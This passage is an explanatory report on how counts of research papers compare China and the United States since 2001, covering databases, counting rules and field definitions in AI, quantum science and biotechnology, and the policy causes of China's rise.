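# China's scientific output compared with that of the United States in artificial intelligence, quantum science and biotechnology since 2001

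## How research papers are counted by country and by field

In 2001 researchers in the United States published far more papers than researchers in China, both in science as a whole and in artificial intelligence (AI), quantum science and biotechnology. By the early 2020s most counts put China ahead in all three fields, but they differ by more than a decade on when it took the lead. Much of this difference comes from analysts' choices, such as which database to search and how to count a paper whose authors work in both countries.

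Bibliometrics is the study of research through counts of publications and citations. Its broadest unit is the work, which is any scholarly output that a database lists. A journal paper appears in a scholarly journal, and a conference paper appears in the proceedings of a conference that accepted it. Conference proceedings are the main outlet for much AI research. A preprint is a paper that its authors post in a public repository such as arXiv, either before formal publication or without it. Books and datasets are also works, and some counts include them.

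### The databases

Many of the figures come from two commercial databases, Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, and Web of Science, owned by the data company Clarivate. Both are selective about what they include. Elsevier takes advice from an international panel of researchers, while Clarivate relies on in-house editors and emphasizes its strictness more. Web of Science is made up of several indexes (science journals, social science journals, conference proceedings, books and others), so two studies that use it may have searched different indexes.

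*Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (Visser, van Eck and Waltman, 2020) matches documents in Scopus with those in Web of Science for 2008 to 2017. Scopus held 27 million documents, and the study's copy of Web of Science, which lacked two of the indexes, held 23 million. Almost 18 million appeared in both, so about a third of the documents in Scopus were missing from that copy of Web of Science, and more than a fifth of the documents in the copy were missing from Scopus.

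The National Science Board, which sets policy for the US National Science Foundation, bases the official American count on Scopus, which includes only papers with an English title and abstract. In *Discovery* (2025), the Board acknowledges that this rule undercounts papers from China and Japan by an amount it cannot measure. Web of Science includes fewer Chinese journals than Scopus. Xie and Freeman, in *Bigger Than You Thought*, found 556 journals from Chinese publishers in Scopus, 316 of them in Chinese. Web of Science had 172 journals published in China, 22 of them in Chinese.

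CNKI, the main database of papers published in Chinese, listed 4,216 journals in science, engineering and mathematics in 2017. It also holds theses, conference proceedings, yearbooks and patents. A count that uses only Scopus or Web of Science misses most of this material.

OpenAlex, a free and open database, includes nearly everything, while the two commercial databases are selective. It launched in 2022 as the successor to a discontinued Microsoft database, and it gathers records from publishers' registries, preprint servers and data repositories. *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'* (Okamura, 2022) put its size at about 239 million works. By January 2026, OpenAlex (2026) reported 477 million. Most of the increase came at once in late 2025, when OpenAlex rewrote its code and added what it described as 190 million new works, including datasets and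 software (OpenAlex, 2025).

Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the records for 2018 to 2024 before and after that rewrite. The share of records that came from journals fell from 61% to 35%, while the number of journal papers rose by only about 1%. Counts of "all works" made in 2022 and 2026 therefore measure different things, even for the same year of publication. It is unclear how much of the surplus is research in the usual sense. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) says that material neither commercial database lists may be a different sort of publication or may have much worse data.

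The databases also date papers differently. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, explain that OpenAlex generally uses a paper's first appearance, often online, while Scopus uses the year of the formal issue. A paper that went online in November 2019 and into an issue in February 2020 belongs to 2019 in OpenAlex and 2020 in Scopus. This difference alone could shift the date when China appears to overtake the United States by a year.

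### From affiliation to country

These counts credit a paper to the country of the institution that an author lists on it, regardless of the author's citizenship. A paper by an American at a university in Shanghai counts for China. Xie and Freeman give the example of five Chinese researchers working in the United States who write a paper together. It counts as an American paper, just as it would if five native-born Americans had written it.

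Going by names, Xie and Freeman estimated that about 17% of the 2016 papers without a Chinese address had at least one author from China. Their test was rough. It counted a Qing Yang as Chinese but not a David Yang, so it misclassified naturalized Americans who kept their full Chinese names. When they gave half the credit by address and half by name, China's share of Scopus papers in 2016 rose from 18.0% to 23.3%. The address is still the better guide to where research gets done, but it is a much weaker guide to where the researchers came from.

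Addresses can also mislead, since some authors list honorary posts and others have moved by the time a paper appears. OpenAlex assigns a work to a country only after its software matches the affiliation to a known institution. Lovakov and Sterligov compared OpenAlex with Scopus for 200 German institutions, using 639 journals that both covered almost equally. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between papers and institutions, but the ranking of the institutions barely changed. This is reassuring for comparisons between countries too, provided that the gaps affect each country about equally. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, found the problem of missing links much worse for papers published since 2024.

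### Whole and fractional counting

Analysts can use whole or fractional counting for papers with authors at institutions in both China and the United States. Whole counting gives one full paper to each country with at least one author. Fractional counting gives each country a share of the paper equal to its share of the authors.

Suppose that, of ten papers, four have authors only in the United States, three have authors only in China, and three are joint papers, each with three authors in China and one in the United States.

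| Papers | US, whole | China, whole | US, fractional | China, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by the US alone | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 by China alone | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 joint papers | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| **Total** | **7** | **6** | **4.75** | **5.25** |

In this example of ten papers, the United States produced four alone, China produced three alone, and the two countries produced three jointly. Whole counting gives each country full credit for the joint papers, so the United States leads by 7 to 6 and the total rises to thirteen. Fractional counting keeps the total at ten by dividing credit for each joint paper according to each country's share of its authors. China leads by this method because it supplies more than two thirds of the authors on the joint papers. If each joint paper had two authors from each country, the United States would stay ahead by 5.5 to 4.5.

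Papers often have authors from more than one country. A paper by one American and nine Europeans counts as one paper for the United States under whole counting and a tenth of a paper under fractional counting. American researchers collaborate abroad more than Chinese researchers do, and the National Science Board's *Publications Output* gives this as the reason that whole counting produces larger American numbers. Even under whole counting, China had overtaken the United States by 2018, with 584,407 papers across all sciences compared with 548,847.

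The choice of counting rule changed which country led among the most-cited papers. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy counted the top 1% of papers by citations for 2018 to 2020. According to Library Learning Space, China had 27.2% and the United States 24.9% by fractional counting, but the United States was slightly ahead when every contributing country got full credit. The Japanese institute divided credit for each paper by institution rather than by author, so fractional counts are not all calculated the same way.

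Fractional and whole counting are both defensible because they measure different things. The National Science Board uses fractional counting for output to measure each country's contribution without counting any paper twice. Okamura used whole counting to measure countries' participation. He points out that when a paper has ten authors from each of ten countries, fractional counting gives each country a credit of 0.1, which hides the fact that all ten took part.

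### The borders of a field

The number of AI papers can vary several-fold depending on how an AI paper is defined. The simplest method is a keyword search. Lu, Tang and Zhou (2023), in *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification*, searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligence" over 2013 to 2022 and got 95,835 results. They then used a longer search from an earlier study, which adds the names of methods such as deep learning and includes the database's own AI category. It returned 662,844 articles, even though it covered fewer of the database's indexes.

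Searches with few terms miss AI papers that name a method but never mention the field. *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications* (2022) gives the example of "random forest", a common machine-learning technique. Searches with many terms pick up papers that have little to do with AI, because they include terms such as "big data" and "information retrieval".

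An indexer can avoid search terms by assigning each journal, and therefore its papers, to a field. The National Science Board sorts journals into 176 subfields, grouped into 14 broad fields. This works well for a subject like dentistry, whose papers appear mostly in dental journals, and poorly for a subject whose papers are spread across the journals of many fields. A paper on a neural network that detects tumours in chest scans is counted as medicine if it appears in a radiology journal. General journals such as *Nature* and *Science* fit no category, so the Board's contractor uses an algorithm to classify their papers individually. Wagner, Zhang and Leydesdorff (2022), in *A discussion of measuring the top-1% most-highly cited publications*, object to the whole method as an "ecological fallacy", an inference from a group to its individual members.

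Automatic classifiers sort papers one at a time, using a model trained on a sample that people have labelled. Lu and colleagues labelled 4,000 articles by hand and combined several models, including one that used journal categories and another that used a list of keywords. The combination found about 97% of the AI articles, and 92% of the articles it selected were about AI. Both figures measure agreement with one team's labels. A team with a stricter definition of AI would train a different classifier, which would count fewer articles as AI.

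*Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) notes that such methods are also harder to check than a list of journals. Their results can change even when no new papers are published. OpenAlex, which assigns subjects by software, re-ran its topic models on 1.27 million works after recovering their missing abstracts, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026).

### Most-cited papers

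A plain count gives every paper the same weight, regardless of its influence. Analysts therefore often count only the most-cited papers, such as the top 10%, the top 1% or the top 100.

Wagner and colleagues identified the top 1% of 2019 papers by ranking that year's 2,041,287 articles, reviews and letters in Web of Science by citations. The paper ranked 20,413th had 38 citations on March 6, 2021, so they included every 2019 paper with at least 38. By whole counting, China had 8,422 of these papers, or 1.67% of its output, and the United States had 7,959, or 1.62%. The difference between the two percentages was not statistically significant.

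Official American figures, which at that point ran only to 2016, had shown a large American lead. The years differ, but Wagner and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to field normalization, in which the analyst divides a paper's citations by the average for its field. Analysts do this because researchers in some fields cite far more than those in others. Wagner and colleagues reject the practice because a few heavily cited papers distort the average and because fields are usually defined by journal categories. David Campbell of Science-Metrix, the firm that prepares the American figures, answered that without normalization, papers from fields with heavy citing fill up the top band. He has a point, since a country's share of an unadjusted band partly reflects which fields it specializes in. The dispute matters less within a single field, where dividing every paper's citations by the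 same average leaves the papers' order unchanged.

The National Science Board leaves conference papers out of its main most-cited measure because Scopus lists them unevenly and researchers generally cite them less than journal papers. This is a serious omission for AI, and the Board publishes a separate comparison for computer science that includes conference papers.

Bands for recent years can still change because citations take time to accumulate, and papers that attract attention late can displace those cited early. Wagner and colleagues quote the Board's rule of waiting at least two years after publication, but their 2019 figures allowed less time than that for most of the year's papers. A paper from December 2019 had had about fifteen months to gather its 38 citations.

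### The crossing year

The crossing year is the first year in which China's annual count exceeds that of the United States and stays above it. A single unusual year therefore does not qualify, and any very recent crossing is provisional.

The year in which China overtakes the United States depends on how papers are counted. Zhu and Liu (2020), in *Comparing like with like*, used whole counting in the main science index of Web of Science. They found that China moved ahead in original research articles in 2018 and led by 463,326 to 365,837 in 2019. When they included every type of document, the United States was still ahead in 2019, by 574,706 to 513,435, and they expected China to pass it in 2020 or 2021. Much of the difference between the two counts comes from meeting abstracts, which are short summaries of conference presentations. Over twenty years, they made up 22% of the American records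 and 4% of the Chinese ones.

A country that overtakes another in annual papers takes longer to overtake it in the total for many years. From 2000 to 2019 the United States published 5.7 million research articles in that index and China 3.4 million, although China published more in both 2018 and 2019. Okamura found the same pattern in biotechnology, where the United States had the higher total for the decade to 2020 but China had the higher annual count by 2021. Figures used to show a trend also have to come from a single edition of the data. The National Science Board warns against comparing figures across its reports because Scopus keeps adding and completing records for past years.

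### The position in 2001

By Zhu and Liu's count, the United States published 221,418 research articles in 2000 and China published 29,141, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The United States also published 12,957 review articles, which survey existing research on a subject, while China published 328 and ranked eighteenth in the world in that category. Xie and Freeman put China's share of Scopus papers that year at 4% by fractional counting. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), which applies fractional counting to OpenAlex data, finds that China produced under 5% of the world's AI publications in 2000, while the United States and the European Union together produced over 57%.

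## All sciences together: the official American count

Every two years the National Science Board publishes *Science and Engineering Indicators*, which includes a count of research papers by country. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, prepares the figures. According to the 2026 edition, China began publishing more papers than the United States in 2017, and by 2024 it was publishing almost two and a half times as many.

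### What the count includes

The count covers journal and conference papers from Scopus in the natural sciences, engineering, medicine and the social sciences. It uses fractional counting. According to NCSES's *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*, it leaves out preprints, working papers, doctoral dissertations, editorials and letters.

NCSES also filters out papers from low-quality outlets. Around 2011, librarians began to notice more papers in Scopus from electronic journals and conferences without real peer review. NCSES now removes outlets that the Directory of Open Access Journals has flagged for poor practice or suspected misconduct. It also removes all papers, whatever their year, from any title that Elsevier has dropped from Scopus since 2014.

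NCSES's *Technical Appendix* reports how many papers the filters removed. The share was 3% or less in the years before 2010 and has been between 5% and 9% a year since 2014. In 2020, the filters removed about 263,000 papers. From 2008 to 2023, India lost 13% of its papers, China 7% and the United States 1.5%. Materials science lost 21%, far more than any other field.

### The trend from 2002 to 2024

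| Year | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 74,940 | 321,622 | 1,157,942 |
| 2005 | 165,262 | 385,012 | 1,491,231 |
| 2010 | 307,848 | 407,406 | 1,916,968 |
| 2016 | 429,614 | 431,848 | 2,335,510 |
| 2017 | 463,411 | 435,539 | 2,425,123 |
| 2020 | 672,772 | 454,221 | 2,873,342 |
| 2024 | 1,078,580 | 439,892 | 3,525,866 |

NCSES extracted the data for the figures up to 2010 in February 2025 and the data for the later figures in August 2025. In the years that both extractions cover, the two counts for each country differ by less than 1%.

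In 2002 the United States published more than four papers for every one from China. In 2024 China had 31% of the world's 3.5 million papers, the United States 12% and India 7%. American output peaked at about 472,000 papers in 2021 and had fallen 7% by 2024, but most of the gap comes from China's growth. China accounted for 51% of the growth in the world's papers between 2014 and 2023, and India for 13%. *Growth of global science* (2026), which uses Web of Science, puts China's share of the growth since about 2000 at 36%.

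China's count grew unevenly, by 38% in 2004 and 37% in 2005 but by only 4% in 2011 and 2% in 2012. Some of the early growth probably reflects wider coverage in Scopus, because the American count also rose by 7% in 2004 and 8% in 2005, and then by less than 1% in 2006. *Bibliometric analysis of world scientific production in Chemical Engineering during 2000-2011* (2020) cites a well-known 2011 forecast by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, that China would overtake the United States in 2013. Because of the slowdown, China was still about 76,000 papers behind in 2013, by the Board's present figures. In chemical engineering, China had already overtaken the United States in 2008.

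The mix of fields also differs widely between the two countries. In 2023, engineering made up 26% of China's papers and 11% of American ones, while health sciences made up 14% of China's and 36% of American ones. Based on these percentages, China published about 247,000 engineering papers and the United States about 49,000. The United States still led in health sciences, with about 156,000 papers to China's 135,000, six years after China had passed it in total papers.

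The National Science Board warns against relying on gross counts, partly because countries reward publication differently and some papers are fraudulent. It therefore also reports the share of each country's journal papers that rank in the top 1% of their field by citations. For China, this share rose from 0.4% in 2006 to 1.3% in 2022, while for the United States it fell from 1.9% to 1.7%. The gap narrowed while China's output grew more than fourfold.

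### Why the crossing year moves

The Board's 2018 edition was the first to put China ahead. Scientific American's *China Declared World's Largest Producer of Scientific Articles* reported its figures for 2016 as more than 426,000 papers for China and nearly 409,000 for the United States. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) gives 2016 counts that are about 3,000 higher for China and about 23,000 higher for the United States. This turns China's lead of some 17,000 papers that year into an American lead of about 2,000, so the 2026 edition has China passing the United States in 2017.

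The reason is more likely to be revised data than a new method, since Science-Metrix's *Bibliometrics indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* describes a similar use of Scopus for every edition from 2016 onward. Elsevier adds missing records for past years, which raises both countries' counts, while the retroactive filters remove more Chinese papers than American ones. The American count for 2018 has grown in the same way, from 422,808 in Instrument Business Outlook's *A Steady Increase* to 441,299.

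Without the filters, the NCSES count might show China overtaking the United States a year earlier, in 2016. If NCSES put back the papers it removed, at each country's average rate for 2008 to 2023, China would have about 462,000 papers for 2016 and the United States about 438,000. This estimate is rough because the share removed varies from year to year, but the two countries were so close in 2016 that small decisions about which journals to trust determine which country led.

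Counts from Web of Science, such as the two by Zhu and Liu, give later dates. *The Rise of China and the Global Production of Scientific Knowledge* (Ku and Mu, 2025) found that the two countries had about the same number of science and technology publications in 2020.

| Count | Database | What it counts | Counting | Crossing year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Board, 2018 edition | Scopus | Journal and conference papers | Fractional | 2016 |
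| National Science Board, 2026 edition | Scopus | Journal and conference papers | Fractional | 2017 |
| Zhu and Liu | Web of Science, science index | Research articles | Whole | 2018 |
| Zhu and Liu | Web of Science, science index | All document types | Whole | After 2019 |
| Ku and Mu | Web of Science | Science and technology publications | Whole | About 2020 |

Whole counting, which favors the United States, accounts for part of the delay. Counting all document types also matters, because it includes review articles as well as the meeting abstracts that swell the American total. In 2019, the United States still produced 29% of the world's review articles and China 17%.

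Web of Science's thinner coverage of Chinese journals lowers China's count. But its science index also omits social science journals, which lowers the American count more than China's, since the social sciences made up 8% of American papers in Scopus in 2023 and 1.5% of Chinese ones.

Caroline Wagner, writing for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, says China overtook the United States around 2018 to 2020, depending on the database. *The rise of China in academic research*, a European Central Bank working paper by Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov, gives the date as 2022 and cites the Board's 2024 edition. This is probably a misreading, because by the Board's current figures China published nearly twice as many papers as the United States in 2022.

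### China's share of the leading journals

*The Geography of Science* (Nagaraj and Yao, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), examines whether China also leads in the most prestigious journals. It covers 44 million publications from nearly 12,000 journals between 1980 and 2022, using data from Dimensions, another large database of papers. China produced 32% of all the papers in 2022 and the United States 15%, somewhat more than the 28% and 14% in the Board's count for that year.

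Nagaraj and Yao put China's share in the top 5% of journals at over 35%. NBER's summary of the paper, *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026), repeats this figure but elsewhere gives 32%, and its chart shows about 28%. The American share was about 24%, so China leads on any of these figures. The trend was similar when Nagaraj and Yao left out papers with authors in more than one region, so joint work with other regions does not explain it.

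A shorter list of journals gives a less favorable result for China. Cozariuc and colleagues used 40 leading journals in six fields and found the following shares for 2017 to 2022.

| Field | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 36% | 21% |
| Physics | 23% | 24% |
| Biology | 12% | 42% |
| Medicine | 4% | 47% |
| Mathematics | 5% | 49% |
| Economics | 2% | 64% |

The two findings are compatible. Five percent of 12,000 journals is about 600, including engineering journals, where China is strongest. The list of 40 journals includes none in engineering, and 18 of the 40 cover mathematics or economics. Nagaraj and Yao also found the United States ahead in biomedical and health research.

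### Research spending and the 2006 plan

China accounted for 5% of the world's spending on research and development in 2000, 16% in 2010 and 30% in 2024. The Board estimates that China passed the United States in 2024, spending $1,028 billion against $1,009 billion. Both figures use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The gap is small enough that later revisions could reverse it. *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China’s Momentum Is Growing* (Agarwal, 2026) cites growth of more than 14% a year in Chinese spending since 2004, over double the American rate.

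China's share of papers has stayed close to its share of spending, at 16% of each in 2010 and about 30% of each in 2024. Changes in spending do not explain the American decline, however. The US share of papers fell from 21% to 12% over those years, while its share of spending slipped only from 31% to 29%. Much of the American spending was never likely to produce papers, because about two thirds of it goes to developing products and processes, and businesses carry out 77% of it. China also overtook the United States in papers seven years before it did so in spending.

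Cozariuc and colleagues tested the effect of government policy more directly. In 2006 China adopted a long-term science plan that prioritized certain research areas, and spending almost doubled by 2010. The researchers treated physics, chemistry, biology and medicine as the plan's target fields and used mathematics and economics for comparison. They then measured how far China's output in the 40 journals diverged from other countries' output after 2006, and whether it diverged more in the target fields.

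Before 2006, trends in the target fields and the comparison group did not differ significantly. Afterward, China's output in the target fields rose by an estimated average of 26% relative to the comparison group, and the gap reached about 85% by 2022. These percentages are hard to interpret because the model adds one to each country's papers per million people before taking logarithms. With rates this small, adding one makes the percentages much lower than the actual percentage change in the number of papers.

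This is the best evidence that state priorities raised output, though it cannot separate the plan's effect from other influences that favored the same fields after 2006. China's programs to recruit scientists from abroad grew in those years, as did the cash rewards that universities paid for papers in the natural sciences. Those rewards would have favored physics over economics even without the plan. Mathematics is also an imperfect comparison, since the plan listed some mathematical research among its aims.

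### More universities and more researchers

China started two programs to build leading universities, Project 211 in 1995 and Project 985 in 1998, and began rapidly expanding higher education in 1999. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) reports that the 116 universities admitted to Project 211 came to receive 70% of national research funding and supervise 80% of doctoral students. These universities' average annual budget rose from about $24 million in 2002 to $113 million in 2015. Universities produce most of China's research, including 83% of its papers in Web of Science.

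The supply of trained researchers grew too. China has awarded more doctorates in science and engineering than the United States every year since 2019, and it awarded 53,000 in 2022. Ku and Mu say government investment and this growth "likely" drove the rise in papers. They do not test the claim, since their study is about how China's rise affected universities elsewhere.

Nagaraj and Yao come closer to measuring how much the number of researchers contributed to China's output. In their data, researchers in China made up 18% of the world total in 2022 but produced 32% of the papers. They conclude that the rise in China's output came from more researchers and, to a large extent, from more papers per researcher. Measuring papers per researcher requires telling researchers apart, which is difficult in China, where 100 surnames cover more than 80% of the population. A database that merges two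 people with the same name overstates output per researcher.

### Returning scientists

Shihang Ru and three colleagues studied scientists who moved back to China, using more than 600,000 papers from highly selective journals between 2003 and 2022. They identified a returnee as someone with an ethnically Chinese name whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to one in China. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief on their results from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that the number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The total was nearly 10,000, more than half of them from the United States.

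Ru and colleagues also found that when a researcher in China first wrote a paper with a returnee, a citation-based score of that researcher's work rose by about 8% in the same year and 15% after three years. They looked at researchers who already had coauthors abroad to separate this effect from the general benefit of working with foreigners. At a typical institution, having one more returnee was associated with a 17% higher score even among scientists who had worked with neither returnees nor foreign colleagues. This association is weaker evidence that returnees improved other scientists' work, because returnees may choose institutions that are already improving.

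Most of these gains are in citations, and they are concentrated in chemistry and physics. Institutions that took in more returnees later published more, but 10,000 people over two decades could have written only a small part of China's papers, which now exceed a million a year. Returnees therefore explain more of China's progress in selective journals than of its lead in total papers.

### Cash rewards and the 2020 reform

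Around 1990, the physics department of Nanjing University began paying its researchers $25 for each paper in a Web of Science journal. Other universities copied the scheme, and the payments grew. Quan and colleagues collected 168 policy documents from 100 universities, dating from 1999 to 2016, and found rewards from $30 to $165,000 per paper. The average for a paper in *Science* or *Nature* reached $43,783, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese scholars ‘win up to £127,000’ for papers in top journals*, when the average professor earned $8,600 a year. Researchers also needed papers in indexed journals for promotion, and universities needed them for rankings and funding.

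There is little evidence that the cash itself raised output. Nanjing published more Web of Science papers than any other Chinese university for seven years in a row in the 1990s, but it was also the first to judge its researchers by such papers, and that may have mattered as much as the money. Quan and colleagues cite Chinese case studies that report higher motivation and productivity after universities introduced rewards.

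Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan made a broader comparison in 2011, using submissions to *Science* from 2000 to 2009. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011) reports that cash bonuses of the kind common in China, South Korea and Turkey led to more submissions but had no effect on success in getting published. *Science* rejects nearly all submissions, however, and extra submissions to less selective journals could well produce extra papers. Rewards may also have raised China's count without any increase in research, by giving authors a reason to send a paper to an indexed journal instead of a Chinese one that Scopus and Web of Science do not cover.

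In February 2020 China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers. They also barred institutions from hiring or promoting researchers solely on their paper or citation counts, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). *Beyond the Binary* (2025) describes the aim as a move away from "SCI Supremacy", the habit of judging research by whether it appears in Web of Science's main science index. Zhu and Liu thought at the time that the reform might slow the growth of China's output.

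China's growth did not slow after that. By the Board's count, its papers increased by 57% from 2016 to 2020 and by 60% from 2020 to 2024. *The Securitization of Science* (2026), which also uses Scopus, finds that China's total rose from about 604,000 publications in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. Most of the increase came from papers with no foreign coauthor, which grew from 464,000 to 1.08 million.

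If bonuses had still been the main cause of China's growth in 2020, an effective ban should have slowed it visibly. Either many universities kept rewarding paper counts in some form, or other causes had become strong enough to sustain the growth. National totals cannot show which explanation is right, because the order applied to the whole country at once and left no group of universities for comparison.

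## Three fields compared in OpenAlex, 2001 to 2021

The National Science Board's total covers all the sciences together. Keisuke Okamura, of the University of Tokyo, used OpenAlex to compare 15 fields with the same method, including artificial intelligence, quantum science and biotechnology. Okamura found that China began producing more AI works a year than the United States around 2020, and had also moved ahead in quantum science and biotechnology by 2021.

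### How Okamura defined the fields

OpenAlex's software assigns most works one or more "concepts", subject labels arranged in a tree. When Okamura used OpenAlex, the tree had 65,026 concepts on six levels. The top level, level 0, had 19 broad subjects such as computer science and mathematics, and level 1 had 284 narrower ones.

Okamura chose 15 concepts from level 1. OpenAlex lists broader and more specific related concepts for each, and Okamura added only the more specific ones to the field. A work labeled "deep learning" or "artificial neural network" therefore counts as AI, but one labeled only "computer science" does not.

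A work can have several labels, so it can count in several fields. The fields are also broad. "Quantum computer" is a single concept on level 3, so Okamura's figures for quantum science cover much more than quantum computing. Okamura accepts that other definitions of the fields could have produced different numbers.

Okamura aimed to measure the "momentum" of each country's research, whatever its format, and so counted works of every kind, giving a dataset the same weight as a journal paper. In recent years, works other than journal papers made up about 40% of the total in AI and more than 20% in biotechnology.

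### Works with no known country

Many OpenAlex records do not identify any author's institution, so the works cannot be assigned to a country. Such works made up about 30–40% of the total in nanotechnology and condensed matter physics in recent years, and 60–80% in agricultural engineering over several decades. Okamura excluded them and assumed that they followed the same trends as the rest.

Some evidence counts against that assumption. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of OpenAlex's data from October 2022, the month Okamura began downloading. In that study, more than 60% of articles lacked institutional information, and the gaps led to a notable undercount of Chinese institutions.

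Even a modest imbalance in missing country data could change which country appears to lead. If China and the United States each produced 100 works in a year, and the records gave no country for 40 of the Chinese works and 30 of the American ones, Okamura's method would show an American lead of 70 to 60. China may therefore have overtaken the United States earlier than Okamura's figures suggest, though how much earlier is unclear.

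Missing country data also make growth harder to measure. Okamura writes in the main text that the share of works without a country fell in every discipline over fifty years, but refers to an upward trend in a footnote. If the share did fall, some of the growth in the Chinese and US totals comes from better records rather than more research.

### When China moved ahead

China produced more than 150,000 AI works in 2021. Okamura gives only approximate dates for when China overtook the United States, and the data end in 2021, so those dates are based on one or two years of Chinese leads.

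The United States once had a very large lead in biotechnology, producing just under half of the world's works from 1971 to 1990. From 2011 to 2020, it produced about a quarter of the output of the ten leading countries, which was still more than China produced.

By the Board's current figures, China overtook the United States in all sciences combined in 2017, about three years earlier than in Okamura's count of AI works. China was not necessarily slower to catch up in AI. The Board's fractional counting and China's large output in engineering both make the date for all sciences earlier, and Scopus, which the Board uses, has fewer records without an address than OpenAlex.

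### Why China's output appears to collapse after 2011

In many of the 15 disciplines, China's annual output rose to a peak around 2011, fell sharply and rose again from about 2016. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024), by Juan Pablo Alperin and colleagues, also reports that China's output fluctuated from year to year while American output kept growing.

Okamura suggested that a fall in the number of researchers might be a major cause, since it could have reduced the number of works about two years later. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, China went from 2.11 researchers per 1,000 employed people in 2008 to 1.52 in 2009. UNESCO's figures show a fall from 1,176 researchers per million people to 847.

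Both figures fell by 28% in a year. Most of the fall is probably due to China changing its definition of a researcher in 2009. Before then, according to the OECD's explanation, reproduced in CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*, only independent research institutions used the definition in the Frascati Manual, the international handbook for research statistics. Universities, businesses and other bodies reported "scientists and engineers", an older UNESCO category.

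The National Science Board's *R&D personnel in selected regions or countries* (2018), which counts technicians and support staff as well as researchers, shows no loss of staff in China. The total rose from 1.97 million in 2008 to 2.29 million in 2009, though some of this increase is also artificial, because China extended its survey of businesses and government bodies in 2009. The total then rose every year, to 3.76 million in 2015, while China's output in OpenAlex was falling.

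The new definition explains the drop in researchers but not the drop in works. Conference papers are an unlikely cause of the latter. If OpenAlex had gained a large number of Chinese conference papers around 2011 and later lost or removed them, a count of journal papers alone should show no peak, but Okamura's journal-only curves follow broadly the same path as the curves for all works.

Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly. From the June 2024 edition of OpenAlex, they selected about 43 million articles, preprints and conference papers from the ten most productive countries, keeping only those that OpenAlex labelled as English. China's output drew level with that of the United States in 2011 and then fell until 2016. They found that the rise and fall came from journal articles. Scopus and Web of Science showed steady growth over the same years.

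They then considered whether OpenAlex had wrongly placed foreign institutions in China. They found 301 Chinese institutions that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016. They checked the 50 with the most papers, and all 50 were in China.

Journal coverage was a more promising explanation. OpenAlex had papers from 4,506 journals for 2011 but none from those journals for 2016. These journals accounted for 41% of China's papers in 2011, and about 92% of their papers had come from CNKI, the Chinese-language database. Among journals present in both years, Zheng and colleagues found that the 50 with the steepest falls went from a combined 55,536 papers to 114, and that 49 of them had reached OpenAlex through CNKI.

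CNKI supplied about 60–70% of China's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011, 35% in 2014 and almost none by 2016. When Zheng and colleagues removed CNKI's papers, the fluctuation disappeared. Their percentages imply that the number of Chinese papers in OpenAlex fell from about 550,000 for 2011 to 360,000 for 2016, but that without CNKI it would have risen from roughly 165,000–220,000 to about 355,000.

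OpenAlex had labelled the CNKI papers as English, but nearly all of them were in Chinese. In a sample of these papers, 99% were written in Chinese. OpenAlex identifies a paper's language from its title and abstract, which Chinese journals often provide in English.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, reached a similar result by starting from the journals. They compared OpenAlex's coverage of 1,987 leading Chinese-language journals with that of Wanfang, another large Chinese database. OpenAlex included 734 of these journals but only 24% of the articles in them. Its coverage peaked around 2010. More than 94% of the articles it had came from its predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph.

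The reason the supply from CNKI stopped is less certain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that CNKI restricted access from abroad, which blocked automated collection, but they describe their evidence as circumstantial. They also studied all fields together, whereas the size of the false peak probably differs among Okamura's disciplines, because OpenAlex included 70% of the Chinese biology journals and 34% of those in industrial technology.

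The loss of CNKI's papers does little to undermine Okamura's crossing years, because almost all of those papers had gone by 2016. From then on, OpenAlex's count of papers labelled as English closely matches the counts in Scopus and Web of Science. However, the loss means that Okamura's figures for 2020 and 2021 largely omit research published in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues cite Chinese statistics showing that Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences published about 997,300 articles in 2023. Authors in China published about 728,700 articles that year in journals in Web of Science's main science index.

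OpenAlex includes only part of CNKI's contents, yet it showed China level with the United States in 2011. A database that included all of them would probably have shown China ahead before then. Whether that would be a fairer comparison depends on what the count is meant to measure. Papers in Chinese are part of China's research output, but relatively few scientists elsewhere can read them.

### Joint papers and affinity

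Okamura used whole counting, so a paper with both American and Chinese authors adds one to each country's total and cannot change which of them leads, but papers that either country writes with other countries can. In 2021, about 40% of American works in each of the three fields had a foreign coauthor, and the Chinese share was much lower, so fractional counting would probably show China overtaking the United States earlier than Okamura found.

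To measure how closely two countries collaborate, Okamura divided their joint papers by all the papers involving either country, and called the result their affinity. If the United States has *U* papers, China has *C*, and *J* of these are joint, then:

affinity = *J* / (*U* + *C* − *J*)

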